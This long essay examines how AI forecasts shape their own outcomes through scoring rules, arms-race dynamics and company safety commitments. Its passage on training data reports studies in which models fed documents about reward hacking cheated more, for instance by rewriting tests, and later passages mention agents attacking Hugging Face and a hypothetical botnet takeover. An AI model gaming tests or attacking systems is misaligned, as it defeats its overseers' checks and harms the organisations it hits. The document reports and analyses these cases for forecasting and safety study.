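A forecaster can publish either 15% or 85% and be right about the probability. Over many similar cases, consistently choosing either figure would produce excellent calibration, and the expected Brier penalty is about 0.13 for both. The forecaster therefore has to choose on some other basis, such as last year's published figure or their own wishes. Someone who fears a race can say 15%, and someone who wants the programme funded can say 85%, without saying anything false. A reader who checks only the track record won't discover that the forecaster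 helped to decide the outcome. The forecaster could avoid the choice by publishing two conditional forecasts, about 15% if each government expects the other to hold back and about 85% if each expects the other to go ahead.

Researchers who design AI "oracles", systems that only answer questions with probabilities, face the same problem. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* discusses a way to train an oracle to report an accurate forecast without optimising which one it reports when several would be accurate. The choice then depends on how training starts and on the details of the search procedure. This is arbitrary, but safer than letting the oracle pick whichever outcome best serves a goal of its own.

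The usual argument for proper scoring rules also fails here, because it assumes that the forecaster's private probability stays the same whatever figure the forecaster announces. In the law-firm case, announcing the accurate 40% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. Announcing 0% lowers the true probability to 20% and the expected penalty to 0.20. The false forecast scores better because it makes the event rarer and so easier to predict. A forecasting competition could reward such a forecast without any judge noticing.

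Under the 1954 result, an accurate forecast exists, but a forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster must know *R*, including how far people will believe the announcement. He also cites Rothschild's later work, which applied a similar analysis to farm prices that suppliers adjust from season to season. If the published forecast was even slightly wrong, the price never settled. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg's later paper, *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), claimed only that at least one correct forecast exists "conceptually" in most self-defeating cases.

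Continuity can fail in ordinary politics. Suppose a government promises to halt the training of large AI models if an official panel puts the chance of a disaster at 50% or more. The true chance is 70% without the halt and 20% with it. The panel then has no accurate figure to announce, because any figure below 50% is far too low and any figure of 50% or more is far too high.

Palacio-Vera's own model helps show which kind of reaction to expect. He distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid the road they expect to be busy are hermits. When nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecaster whom everyone believes will be right, so the hard part is being believed. With enough hermits, the hard part is working out what will happen, as in ordinary forecasting. AI forecasts have both audiences.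 A firm that buys AI because its rivals are buying it is a tracker, while a government that steps in only when it expects companies to be careless is a hermit.

### Forecasts that hide their own mistakes

People usually notice when a forecast is bad, but King and Mertens argue that they may not if the forecast is self-fulfilling, because its success removes the signal that something went wrong. They imagine police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high, unaware that a software fault has made the predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they see and record more crime, so the predictions look good. Another captain changes which officers patrol each area but not how many. At the end of the month she sees that the predictions were no use, so only she has a reason to complain to the software team.

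The first captain's predictions could succeed without any change in what criminals did, because extra patrols changed the measurement. King and Mertens distinguish this from an effect on what is being predicted, as when a teacher gives a promising student harder work and the student learns more. AI forecasts can have both effects. An employer who believes Suleyman's forecast about office tasks might stop hiring trainees and buy AI tools, which would change how the office works. The same employer might ask managers to report how many tasks they have "automated". Eighteen months later the figures would look impressive even if the remaining staff were quietly correcting the software's mistakes. The employer would then trust the next forecast more, even though the employer's own decisions had helped the first one succeed.

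Machine-learning researchers study a version of this problem called performative prediction, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced in 2020. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default, and charges those borrowers more interest. The higher payments make some of them default, and when the bank retrains the model on the new data, these defaults count as evidence that the borrowers were risky. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. They proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if the data change little enough when the model changes and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If the data change too much, retraining may never settle on one model.

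A stable model may still have a larger error than another model would have if that other model were used and influenced the outcome. In the law-firm example, 40% is stable because the forecaster who announces it sees no reason to change it, but announcing 0% earns a better score by changing the firms' behaviour. Similarly, the bank's stable model might be one under which many borrowers default who would have repaid at a lower interest rate, and the bank would have no reason to find this out because the model's predictions are accurate.

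### Evidence from AI

A convincing demonstration that a forecast can change its own outcome needs a forecast that carries no information, so that any effect must come from people's reaction to it. The best-known example is Rosenthal and Jacobson's 1968 experiment at an American elementary school, which King and Mertens describe. The researchers gave the children an intelligence test, told the teachers that it identified children who were about to "bloom", and then picked about a fifth of the children at random for that label. Eight months later, these children had gained more on the test than the rest. Biggs notes that such experiments are hard to repeat because teachers who have read about the first one are suspicious of lists from psychologists.

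The effect of publishing a forecast is hard to test because nobody can show the forecast to only a random half of the world's governments. A forecasting platform could run a similar experiment on a small scale by publishing a random half of its forecasts, keeping the rest sealed, and comparing how often the forecast events happened in each group. Without such experiments, most claims about the effects of AI forecasts depend on documents and testimony.

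**Moore's law.** In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. Sarma and colleagues describe how the Semiconductor Industry Association turned this trend into a plan by using it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped firms, investors and governments coordinate long-term research and spending. They quote Moore saying in 1996 that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it failed to keep pace. This is the best-supported historical case because it rests on both documents and the testimony of someone at the centre of the industry. That evidence does not show how much slower progress would have been without the roadmaps. Belief in a target was also not enough to make it achievable, since a target of doubling every month would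 have failed whatever anyone believed.

Moore's law also fits the definitions awkwardly. Chip companies knew that their own efforts kept it true, so by Biggs's second condition it was closer to the convention of driving on the left than to a bank run. King and Mertens argue that a prediction everyone accepts only because acting on it will make it true has stopped working as a prediction and become a means of reaching the outcome. An industry forecast can become a shared target in this way with its wording unchanged. The same could happen to METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI agents complete if companies began to set their budgets by it, but that is a conjecture.

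**Investment.** Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up AI development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment, but they give no data for this. The mechanism is plausible because companies need large sums for chips and power before they have anything to sell, and investors provide the money only if they expect a return. The effect is hard to isolate because an impressive new model raises both forecasts and investment, so the two would rise together even if no investor read a forecast.

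Investors' money can also make a belief about returns come true without showing that the belief about technology behind it is correct. Biggs uses Charles Ponzi's scheme in Boston after the First World War as a natural experiment. Ponzi promised investors a 50% profit in 45 days from trading postal reply coupons, a trade he never attempted. He paid early investors from later investors' deposits, so for a while the promise came true and drew in more believers. AI companies, unlike Ponzi, have real products, but their rising share prices are similarly weak evidence for a forecast of AGI, because investors' belief in the forecast can push the prices up by itself.

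In 1948, Merton described how expecting a war can help to cause it. The representatives of two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, so each treats the other's defensive moves as threats, and their stockpiles grow. The worry about AI is that American officials who expect China to rush towards superintelligence will start a rushed programme of their own, which Chinese officials will take as proof that they must hurry. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. *AI 2027* depicts a race between the United States and China, though the AI Futures Project denies intending to bring it about.

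The idea of a race to AGI has reached policymakers. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. But the recommendation doesn't show that forecasts caused the rivalry. The United States had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT made AGI a popular subject. The mechanism of a self-fulfilling race is well understood, but the race remains a conjecture without records showing that officials in one country changed a decision because of a forecast, and that officials in the other responded to that change.

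Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which include predictions that AI systems will deceive people or escape control. Some researchers suspect that a model may learn from such text how an AI is supposed to behave. Researchers can test this by training two otherwise identical models on different text.

In January 2025 researchers at Anthropic published *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating, for example by rewriting the tests that check a program instead of fixing the program. The researchers generated two sets of artificial documents, one claiming that the company's Claude models often cheat and the other claiming that they rarely do. The documents discussed cheating without demonstrating it. Models trained on the first set cheated more in later tests. Further training of the kind that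 makes a model a helpful assistant removed the most serious cheating, but some subtler effects remained.

For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues varied the text used in models' initial training. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Adding artificial documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. The differences shrank but did not disappear after the models were trained to act as assistants.

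These two studies come closest to the schoolroom experiment, because the researchers controlled which "forecast" each model received. They show that text about AI behavior can change how a model behaves. They do not establish whether published warnings have made any commercial model more dangerous. The researchers chose how much artificial text to add, while real essays about AI risk are a tiny part of the web, and the large fall from 45% to 9% measures the benefit of reassuring text rather than the harm of alarming text. The results also suggest that developers can counter the effect by leaving warnings out of the training data or balancing them with other text, so nobody would have to stop publishing them.

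This route also differs from Merton's bank, where depositors had to believe the rumour for it to come true. A warning in a model's training data can affect the model whether or not anyone believes it, so a novel about a murderous computer might have the same effect as a careful forecast.

### When people heed a warning

A warning that people heed is a self-defeating forecast, so it looks wrong afterwards. Suppose that in January a forecaster gives a 60% chance that criminals using AI will shut down a hospital network by the end of the year. Hospitals then spend heavily on repairing their systems, and no network is shut down. The chance may have been 60% until the repairs reduced it to 10%, or it may have been 10% all along and the repairs achieved nothing. Either way, the chance of a year without a shutdown was 90%, so the outcome is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

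The forecaster would still score worse than a sceptic under a scoring rule that ignores the repairs. The Brier penalty for a forecast of 60% is 0.36, while a sceptic who had said 10% would receive 0.01, even if the sceptic was wrong about the danger and would have left the hospitals exposed. King and Mertens regard self-defeating predictions as less troublesome than self-fulfilling ones, because a visible failure prompts people to look for the mistake. When the prediction was a warning, though, people may misidentify the mistake. Hospital managers who conclude that the danger was imaginary may cut the repair budget and bring the danger back.

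Any forecaster whose predicted disaster didn't happen can claim that people heeded the warning, whether or not they did. The claim is credible only if the forecaster recorded in advance what would count as heeding it. For example, the forecaster might write "60% if hospitals leave these systems unrepaired, 10% if most of them finish the repairs by June." Having specified the precaution and how much it should reduce the risk, the forecaster can't credit the repairs for preventing the disaster if few hospitals finish them.

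Investigators also need a dated account of what people did and why. If the hospitals ordered the repairs a year before the warning, the forecaster may have been right about the danger but gets no credit for averting it. Minutes showing that a hospital board cited the forecast when it voted to fund the repairs are much better evidence of the forecast's influence than a minister's later tribute. Investigators can also check whether the danger was real even if no harm followed, by counting attempted break-ins or by attacking copies of the unrepaired systems in a laboratory.

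The best test is to compare hospitals that acted on the warning with hospitals that ignored it. Suppose attackers broke into 8 of the 400 hospitals that made the repairs (2%) and 20 of the 100 that did not (20%). If the danger had been exaggerated and the repairs useless, the two rates should be about the same. The hospitals that made no repairs may have been careless in other ways too, which would make the repairs look more effective than they were. The comparison would be more reliable if the supplier had been short of engineers and had scheduled the repairs in random order.

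Investigators could not make such a comparison for a danger like the one in Hubinger's estimate, since nobody can observe a second world where people ignored the warning. They would have to rely on the conditional forecasts, the dated decisions and tests on the systems themselves. For example, they could keep copies of the models from before developers added a precaution, and check under secure conditions whether those copies do what the warning described.

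## Forecasts by people who can act on them

A forecaster who warns hospitals about attacks can change the outcome only if somebody listens. The head of an AI laboratory can also directly affect what they forecast, by deciding how many chips to buy, when to start training a model and whether to release it. When they predict what AI will do by 2028, the forecast is partly about their own decisions, so listeners have to work out whether it is an expectation, a plan or a promise.

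### Four statements about one event

The head of a laboratory could make four different statements about the possibility that the laboratory will have an AI system able to do research on its own by March 2028.

| Statement | Example | What supports it | What breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate | "There is a 60% chance that we will have it by then." | Trends, test results and the speaker's record on earlier forecasts | Many such forecasts turn out badly calibrated; one miss is weak evidence |
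| Goal | "We aim to have it by then." | Money, staff and a plan | The laboratory stops trying |
| Commitment | "We promise our customers that they will have it by then." | The power to deliver, a penalty for failing, and earlier promises kept | The date passes and the customers have not released the laboratory from its promise |
| Threat or offer | "We will put it off if our rivals put theirs off." | The power and a reason to follow through, and a way for rivals to check | The rivals put theirs off and the laboratory goes ahead anyway |

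If March 2028 passes without the system, only the promise to customers has clearly failed. A 60% estimate includes a 40% chance of failure, and a laboratory can sincerely pursue a goal it expects to miss.

A threat has the same structure as an offer, except that the listener doesn't want what the speaker says they will do. "We will train our models abroad if Congress passes this bill" is a threat. Neither gets tested if the condition is never met, so a speaker risks little by making an offer when the condition is unlikely. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic, describes the company's early pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. The blogger calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival will always refuse.

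That complaint is fair if a refusal is certain. But some rivals may each want to slow down and keep going only because they fear the others will exploit a pause. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which this is one of four possible situations. Since neither rival will stop first, they need an offer to stop if the other does, and a way to check whether the other has stopped.

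### Whether people can predict their own choices

An estimate from the head of a laboratory seems to include a probability for what the laboratory will decide. Some philosophers deny that anyone can put a probability on a choice they are still making. Isaac Levi summed up this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn had argued in 1977 that a theory of rational decision should contain no probabilities for the acts a person is choosing between.

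One of their arguments is about betting. Decision theorists often measure a belief by the odds at which a person would bet on it, so someone who will pay up to $20 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains is treating the chance of rain as 20%. Suppose the head of a laboratory is deciding whether to start a training run or wait, and waiting is worth $100 more to her than starting. A bookmaker offers her a $4 ticket that pays $20 if she starts. Buying it and starting would earn her $16, which is less than the $100 she would give up by not waiting, so she refuses. If the ticket instead costs $40 and pays $200, the odds are the same but she can earn $160, so she buys it and starts. Her choices depend on the size of the profit and on her preferences, so they don't measure how likely she thought she was to start.

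The other argument is that she would have no use for such a probability. To choose well, she has to compare what would happen if she started with what would happen if she waited, and that comparison doesn't depend on how likely she is to start. Levi also thought the probability could interfere with choosing. If she is certain that she will take the best option and knows which one it is, she has to give the others a probability of zero, which leaves her with no choice to make.

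Wlodek Rabinowicz examined these arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and concluded that people can predict their own choices while deliberating. Offering someone a bet on her own choice changes the choice, so the bet is a poor way to measure her belief about it, but she can still have the belief. A probability that doesn't help her with this choice may help her with another, such as how much electricity to order for next month. Alan Hájek also defended self-prediction in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). Someone who has broken her diet every weekend for a year has good evidence about next weekend, and she still has that evidence while she decides what to eat.

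The dispute leaves most of a laboratory's forecasts unaffected, because they are not about its own choices. Whether a training run will produce a good researcher, if the company starts it, depends on the technology, and Levi and Spohn don't object to giving that a probability. Their thesis also concerns a choice that someone is making now, so it need not rule out an engineer's estimate of what the board will decide in 2028. Outsiders can still estimate what the company will do. A reader can therefore ask the laboratory for a forecast conditional on each course it might take, and estimate the probability of each course independently.

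Even if Rabinowicz is right, a company that gives only one overall figure doesn't show what it assumes about its own decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company is handing more and more of its AI development to AI systems. It argues that, with enough computing power, the trend points to a system that can design its own successor, known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic adds that this "is not inevitable", which matters because Anthropic is one of the companies producing the trend and could hand over less. The forecast is incomplete until the company also states what it intends to do. Anscombe's student was in the same position when he said he was going to fail, because his past results were evidence but he could still decide to study.

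### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

Central banks forecast economies that their own interest rates affect, so they face the same problem as AI companies and have dealt with it for longer. Suppose a central bank has cut rates almost to zero in a recession and announces that they will stay there for three years. If firms take this as a forecast that the economy will be weak for three years, they may invest less. If they take it as a promise to keep rates low even after a recovery, they may invest more, because they can count on cheap loans in good times.

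Campbell, Evans and colleagues named the two kinds of announcement in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (2012). Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, forecasts the economy and the bank's likely response. Odyssean guidance publicly commits the bank to a future action. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A central bank has a similar reason to bind itself, since it will be tempted to raise rates as soon as the economy recovers. Campbell and colleagues found that when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, unexpectedly signalled tighter policy, private forecasters tended to lower their forecasts of unemployment. Higher rates alone would normally lead them to raise those forecasts, so they may have thought the bank had seen signs of a stronger economy.

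Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, was meant to be Odyssean, a commitment that would bind the company's later decisions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the policy required the company to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this requirement with more flexible responses. A board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

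Pressure from competitors was foreseeable in 2023, and a binding commitment is meant to hold under that kind of pressure. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that stopping alone might not make anyone safer if less careful companies carried on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance but says the company broke promises that people had relied on. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers aspirational goals.

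An earlier change had raised the same issue. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its safety levels by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in 2025, its policy no longer contained that promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated". Anthropic later pointed out that its policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level, although the original promise had also covered tests for early warning signs. In both cases Anthropic had written the policy and could rewrite it, so neither commitment bound the company very tightly. Readers should give a commitment that a company can revise alone about as much weight as a statement of present intention.

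Besides forecasts and promises, the Federal Reserve has published its officials' policy recommendations in the form of projections. In January 2012 it began to release their projections for interest rates alongside those for growth, unemployment and inflation. It asked each official to assume the policy he or she considered appropriate, rather than the policy the committee would probably adopt. Suppose one official thinks the rate should be 3% next year but expects her colleagues to outvote her and set 4%. She submits 3%, along with the inflation she would expect at 3%. A newspaper would be wrong to report these figures as what she expects to happen, because they assume the committee adopts the rate she recommends.

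### How a condition disappears from a headline

Conditional forecasts about AI lose their conditions in a similar way. Suppose an executive gives her company a 70% chance of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 if AI development does not slow down, and a 20% chance if it does. She puts the chance of a slowdown at 40%.

| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of the researcher in that case | Contribution to the total |
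| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No slowdown | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Slowdown | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 50% |

Her overall forecast is 50%. A journalist who writes "AI chief sees 70% chance of automated researcher by 2028" quotes a number she gave but leaves out the case in which she thinks success is unlikely. Even if her forecasts are well calibrated, anyone who records only headlines like this will conclude that she is badly overconfident.

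Her overall forecast also changes when her advocacy succeeds. If she campaigns for a slowdown and its probability rises to 80%, her overall forecast falls to 30%, even though she hasn't changed her mind about the technology. If the slowdown is partly her own decision, the 40% includes a prediction of her own choice, and she might decline to make that prediction for Levi's reasons.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

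Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that in an October 2025 livestream, Altman said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He also stated these as goals, calling them the core thrust of the company's research programme. "Plausible" is a weak estimate, since someone could use the word for an event they give a 25% chance.

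In June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief researcher, published a more cautious version. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* compares the two versions. Altman and Pachocki described an "internal belief" that by March 2028 the company "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems in tandem with people. This estimate concerns a different event from the original aim. If AI systems did 40% of OpenAI's research alongside human colleagues in 2028, the June estimate would look right even though OpenAI would appear to have missed its original aim. The post still listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's core goals.

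In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had its research intern, defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported "strong progress" towards the researcher it was aiming to have in 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* went further, saying that the company "clearly expects to hit" its target for a "publicly available" system. But OpenAI could make strong progress and still expect to miss the target, and Altman's sentence about having a researcher did not mention releasing one to the public.

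OpenAI's published evidence supports the goal better than it supports the date. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), by mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth of computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The research organisation logged 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human work, whereas in June the agents' total had still been below the humans'. These figures show that OpenAI is serious about automating research, but they measure effort rather than discoveries, and agents still rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI acknowledged that the tasks hardest to automate could eventually limit progress. For example, if people had to do a fifth of the work at their present speed, research could go at most five times as fast, even if machines did the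 rest instantly.

The date also depends on an unstated condition, that OpenAI considers it safe to proceed. OpenAI said in the September post that it did not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, and it had already paused some training after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In a post of 30 November, reported in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control of the future. If OpenAI keeps to this, it might miss March 2028 on purpose. An outsider who sees no automated researcher by then will need to know whether the company couldn't build one or chose to wait.

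### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, that AI companies should slow down. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines a law. Both essays mix estimates, requests and commitments, and a reader can accept some of these and reject others.

| Essay | What Amodei wrote | Kind of statement |
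| --- | --- | --- |
| First | AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer | Estimate |
| First | In 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet | Estimate |
| First | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" | Request |
| First | Companies in democracies should agree on limits, and democracies should seek agreement with authoritarian governments | Request |
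| First | Anthropic will give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access | Commitment |
| Second | AI may be able to build its own successor "in the near future" | Estimate |
| Second | The law should make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Request |
| Second | Anthropic will wait 14 days | Commitment |
| Second | If Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop" | Commitment, on a condition |

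Amodei's estimate about the swarm concerns only what it could do. He was responding to the Hugging Face attack, and he imagined agents as badly aligned as the ones involved but more capable. He wrote that a swarm of them "could be capable" of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He may still have been right about the capability if no such takeover happens by September 2027. Researchers could test it more directly by letting agents try to take over a sealed copy of a large network.

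Amodei phrases "We must slow" as a statement but uses it to make a request. If "we" meant only Anthropic, the sentence would be close to a promise, but if it means the industry, it is a request to competitors and governments. The plan that follows supports the second reading. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed to only outside scrutiny on its own, and that actual slowing always depended on others. Amodei also wanted the US government to grant an exemption from competition law, which competitors risk breaking if they agree on how fast to develop products.

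Altman and Musk replied within days. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" without committing to anything. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman later went further, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said that companies need not wait for a law or an exemption before starting, and that OpenAI now wrote a "safety case" before any reinforcement-learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable.

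The international request faces a harder problem, which is verification. Amodei compared a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, while a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. A limit might still be worth having even if it is hard to enforce, but any commitment that a government might make in reply would be weaker because the other side could not tell whether it was being kept.

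"We would stop" is the hardest sentence to classify, because Amodei could be promising to stop or predicting what Anthropic would do. In either case, the condition is a belief held inside the company, so outsiders can't observe whether it has been met. The abandoned 2023 policy at least tied stopping to thresholds that evaluators could test. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice it could not build AI safely, or that it would then stop, because he sees no explanation for either.

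### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic began to give evaluators access. In October it agreed to an independent assessment by METR, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which gives some outside support to Amodei's estimate that progress had sped up. thezvi welcomes the access but says evaluators have less of it than employees do, partly because the company has trade secrets to protect. By that account, Anthropic has kept part of its commitment.

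The company also slowed down somewhat, a step not promised in the first essay. For its next model, it moved the start of pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text) from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

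Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period on recursive self-improvement, while Amodei wanted the law to require at least 60 days. These positions are consistent, because a company may be willing to wait 60 days if its rivals must do the same, but unwilling to fall 60 days behind them. The 14-day period gives readers a rough idea of how much delay Anthropic will accept alone, which they could not have learned from Amodei's request.

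Other evidence about the company's intentions is mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a list by the critic Nathan Calvin that includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei answered with a list that included the company's decision to delay its Mythos model. Both lists fit a company that aims to stay at the frontier but is willing to give up part of its lead. The first essay says outright that pacing does not mean halting technical progress.

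Outsiders can do little to check the delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The same post cites the best evidence that the delay was real. In its IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did postpone something, although the dates still come only from the company.

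The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because it exempts safety work and Anthropic decides which work that is. Much research could count as either safety or capabilities work. For example, a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning may make the model both safer and more capable. An evaluator who could read the project records and question the staff might find a project wrongly classed as safety work. The value of the promise to wait therefore depends on how much access Anthropic gives evaluators under its promise to let them in.

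## How an honest forecast can persuade by selection

Forecasters can believe every number they publish and still lead readers towards a preferred conclusion by choosing the question, defining the event, and deciding which results to publish and when. Similarly, Anthropic has some control over what its 14-day rule means because it decides which research counts as safety work.

### Choices that need no false number

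Suppose a forecaster gives an AI capability a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, with 2028 the single most likely year. She can truthfully tell a reporter either that 2028 is the most likely year or that there is a 65% chance the capability won't have arrived by the end of that year. A campaigner for urgent regulation would prefer the first statement, and a company hoping to avoid regulation would prefer the second. The AI Futures Project faced this kind of choice when it picked the year for *AI 2027*.

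The choice of question can matter even more. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, two questions about automation produced median dates almost 70 years apart, and a writer could quote either date accurately. Authors have the same freedom in choosing definitions. "Automated programmer" could mean a system that passes a set of coding tests or one that a bank would trust to change its payment software without supervision. Those systems may arrive years apart, but a headline would call either one an "automated programmer".

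Authors also choose when to publish. In the summer of 1988, heat, drought and fires in the United States led to cover stories about the greenhouse effect. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who had long argued that the effect was plausible, welcomed the attention in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* (1988). But he feared that if the next summer was cold and wet, the public would lose interest and scientists would lose some credibility. One hot summer was weak evidence about the climate, but it made people much more willing to believe a forecast of warming. A forecast about dangerous AI is likewise more persuasive if it is published the week after a dramatic incident.

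A team can also choose which revisions to announce. Suppose its median date moves three months earlier or three months later each quarter, with equal probability. Over four years there will be about eight moves in each direction, and the date will end up roughly where it began. If the team announces only the moves towards an earlier date, without giving the date itself, readers will hear about eight true statements that add up to a shift of about two years.

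### Why detail persuades

An author can also turn a probability into a story. Adding a detail can't make a story more probable, because whenever the detailed version happens, the shorter version happens too. But Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge the detailed version more probable, and named this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

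In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second, apparently because it sounded more like her. When other students chose which statement to bet on for $10, 56% still made the mistake. In a version that asked for ratings, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses also made it.

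Some of these students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That doesn't explain the results of the forecasting experiments, because each person saw only one version. In 1982, some of a group of 245 students estimated the chance of a deadly flood the following year, and the rest estimated the chance of a deadly flood caused by an earthquake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, took part in a similar experiment. Some judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and the others judged the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The averages below are geometric means.

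| Event in 1983 | Estimate for the event alone | Estimate with a cause added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A North American flood drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% (a Californian earthquake causes it) |
| The superpowers suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (and the Soviet Union invades Poland) |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% (and oil prices rise dramatically) |

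The analysts who read about the invasion gave the less probable outcome more than three times the probability. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people given a cause and an effect naturally judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. An invasion of Poland might well have ended diplomatic relations, and this high conditional probability raised the estimate for the whole story, even though the invasion itself was unlikely.

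Another of their experiments supports this explanation. In it, 58% of students thought a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question gave the age of a second, unrelated man instead, so that age no longer seemed to explain the heart attack, only 29% made the equivalent mistake.

In a good AI scenario, each event leads to the next. A company automates its programming, so its research speeds up, so a rival government steals the model, and so on. If a story has ten independent steps that are each 80% likely, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of happening (0.8¹⁰), but a reader who finds each step plausible may believe the ending is about 80% likely.

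Multiplying the probabilities of each step can mislead a sceptic too, because the steps in an AI scenario are rarely independent. Automated programming, for example, would make automated research more likely. If the first of ten steps has an 80% chance, and each later step has a 95% chance once the one before it has happened, the whole story has about a 50% chance. The same ending might also come about in ways the story doesn't mention. People who plan for a good outcome can misjudge their chances as well. A plan that needs ten independent things to go right, each with a 90% chance, will fail about 65% of the time. Detail therefore makes a reassuring ten-step plan for safe AI seem more likely to work than it is, just as it makes a frightening story seem more likely to come true.

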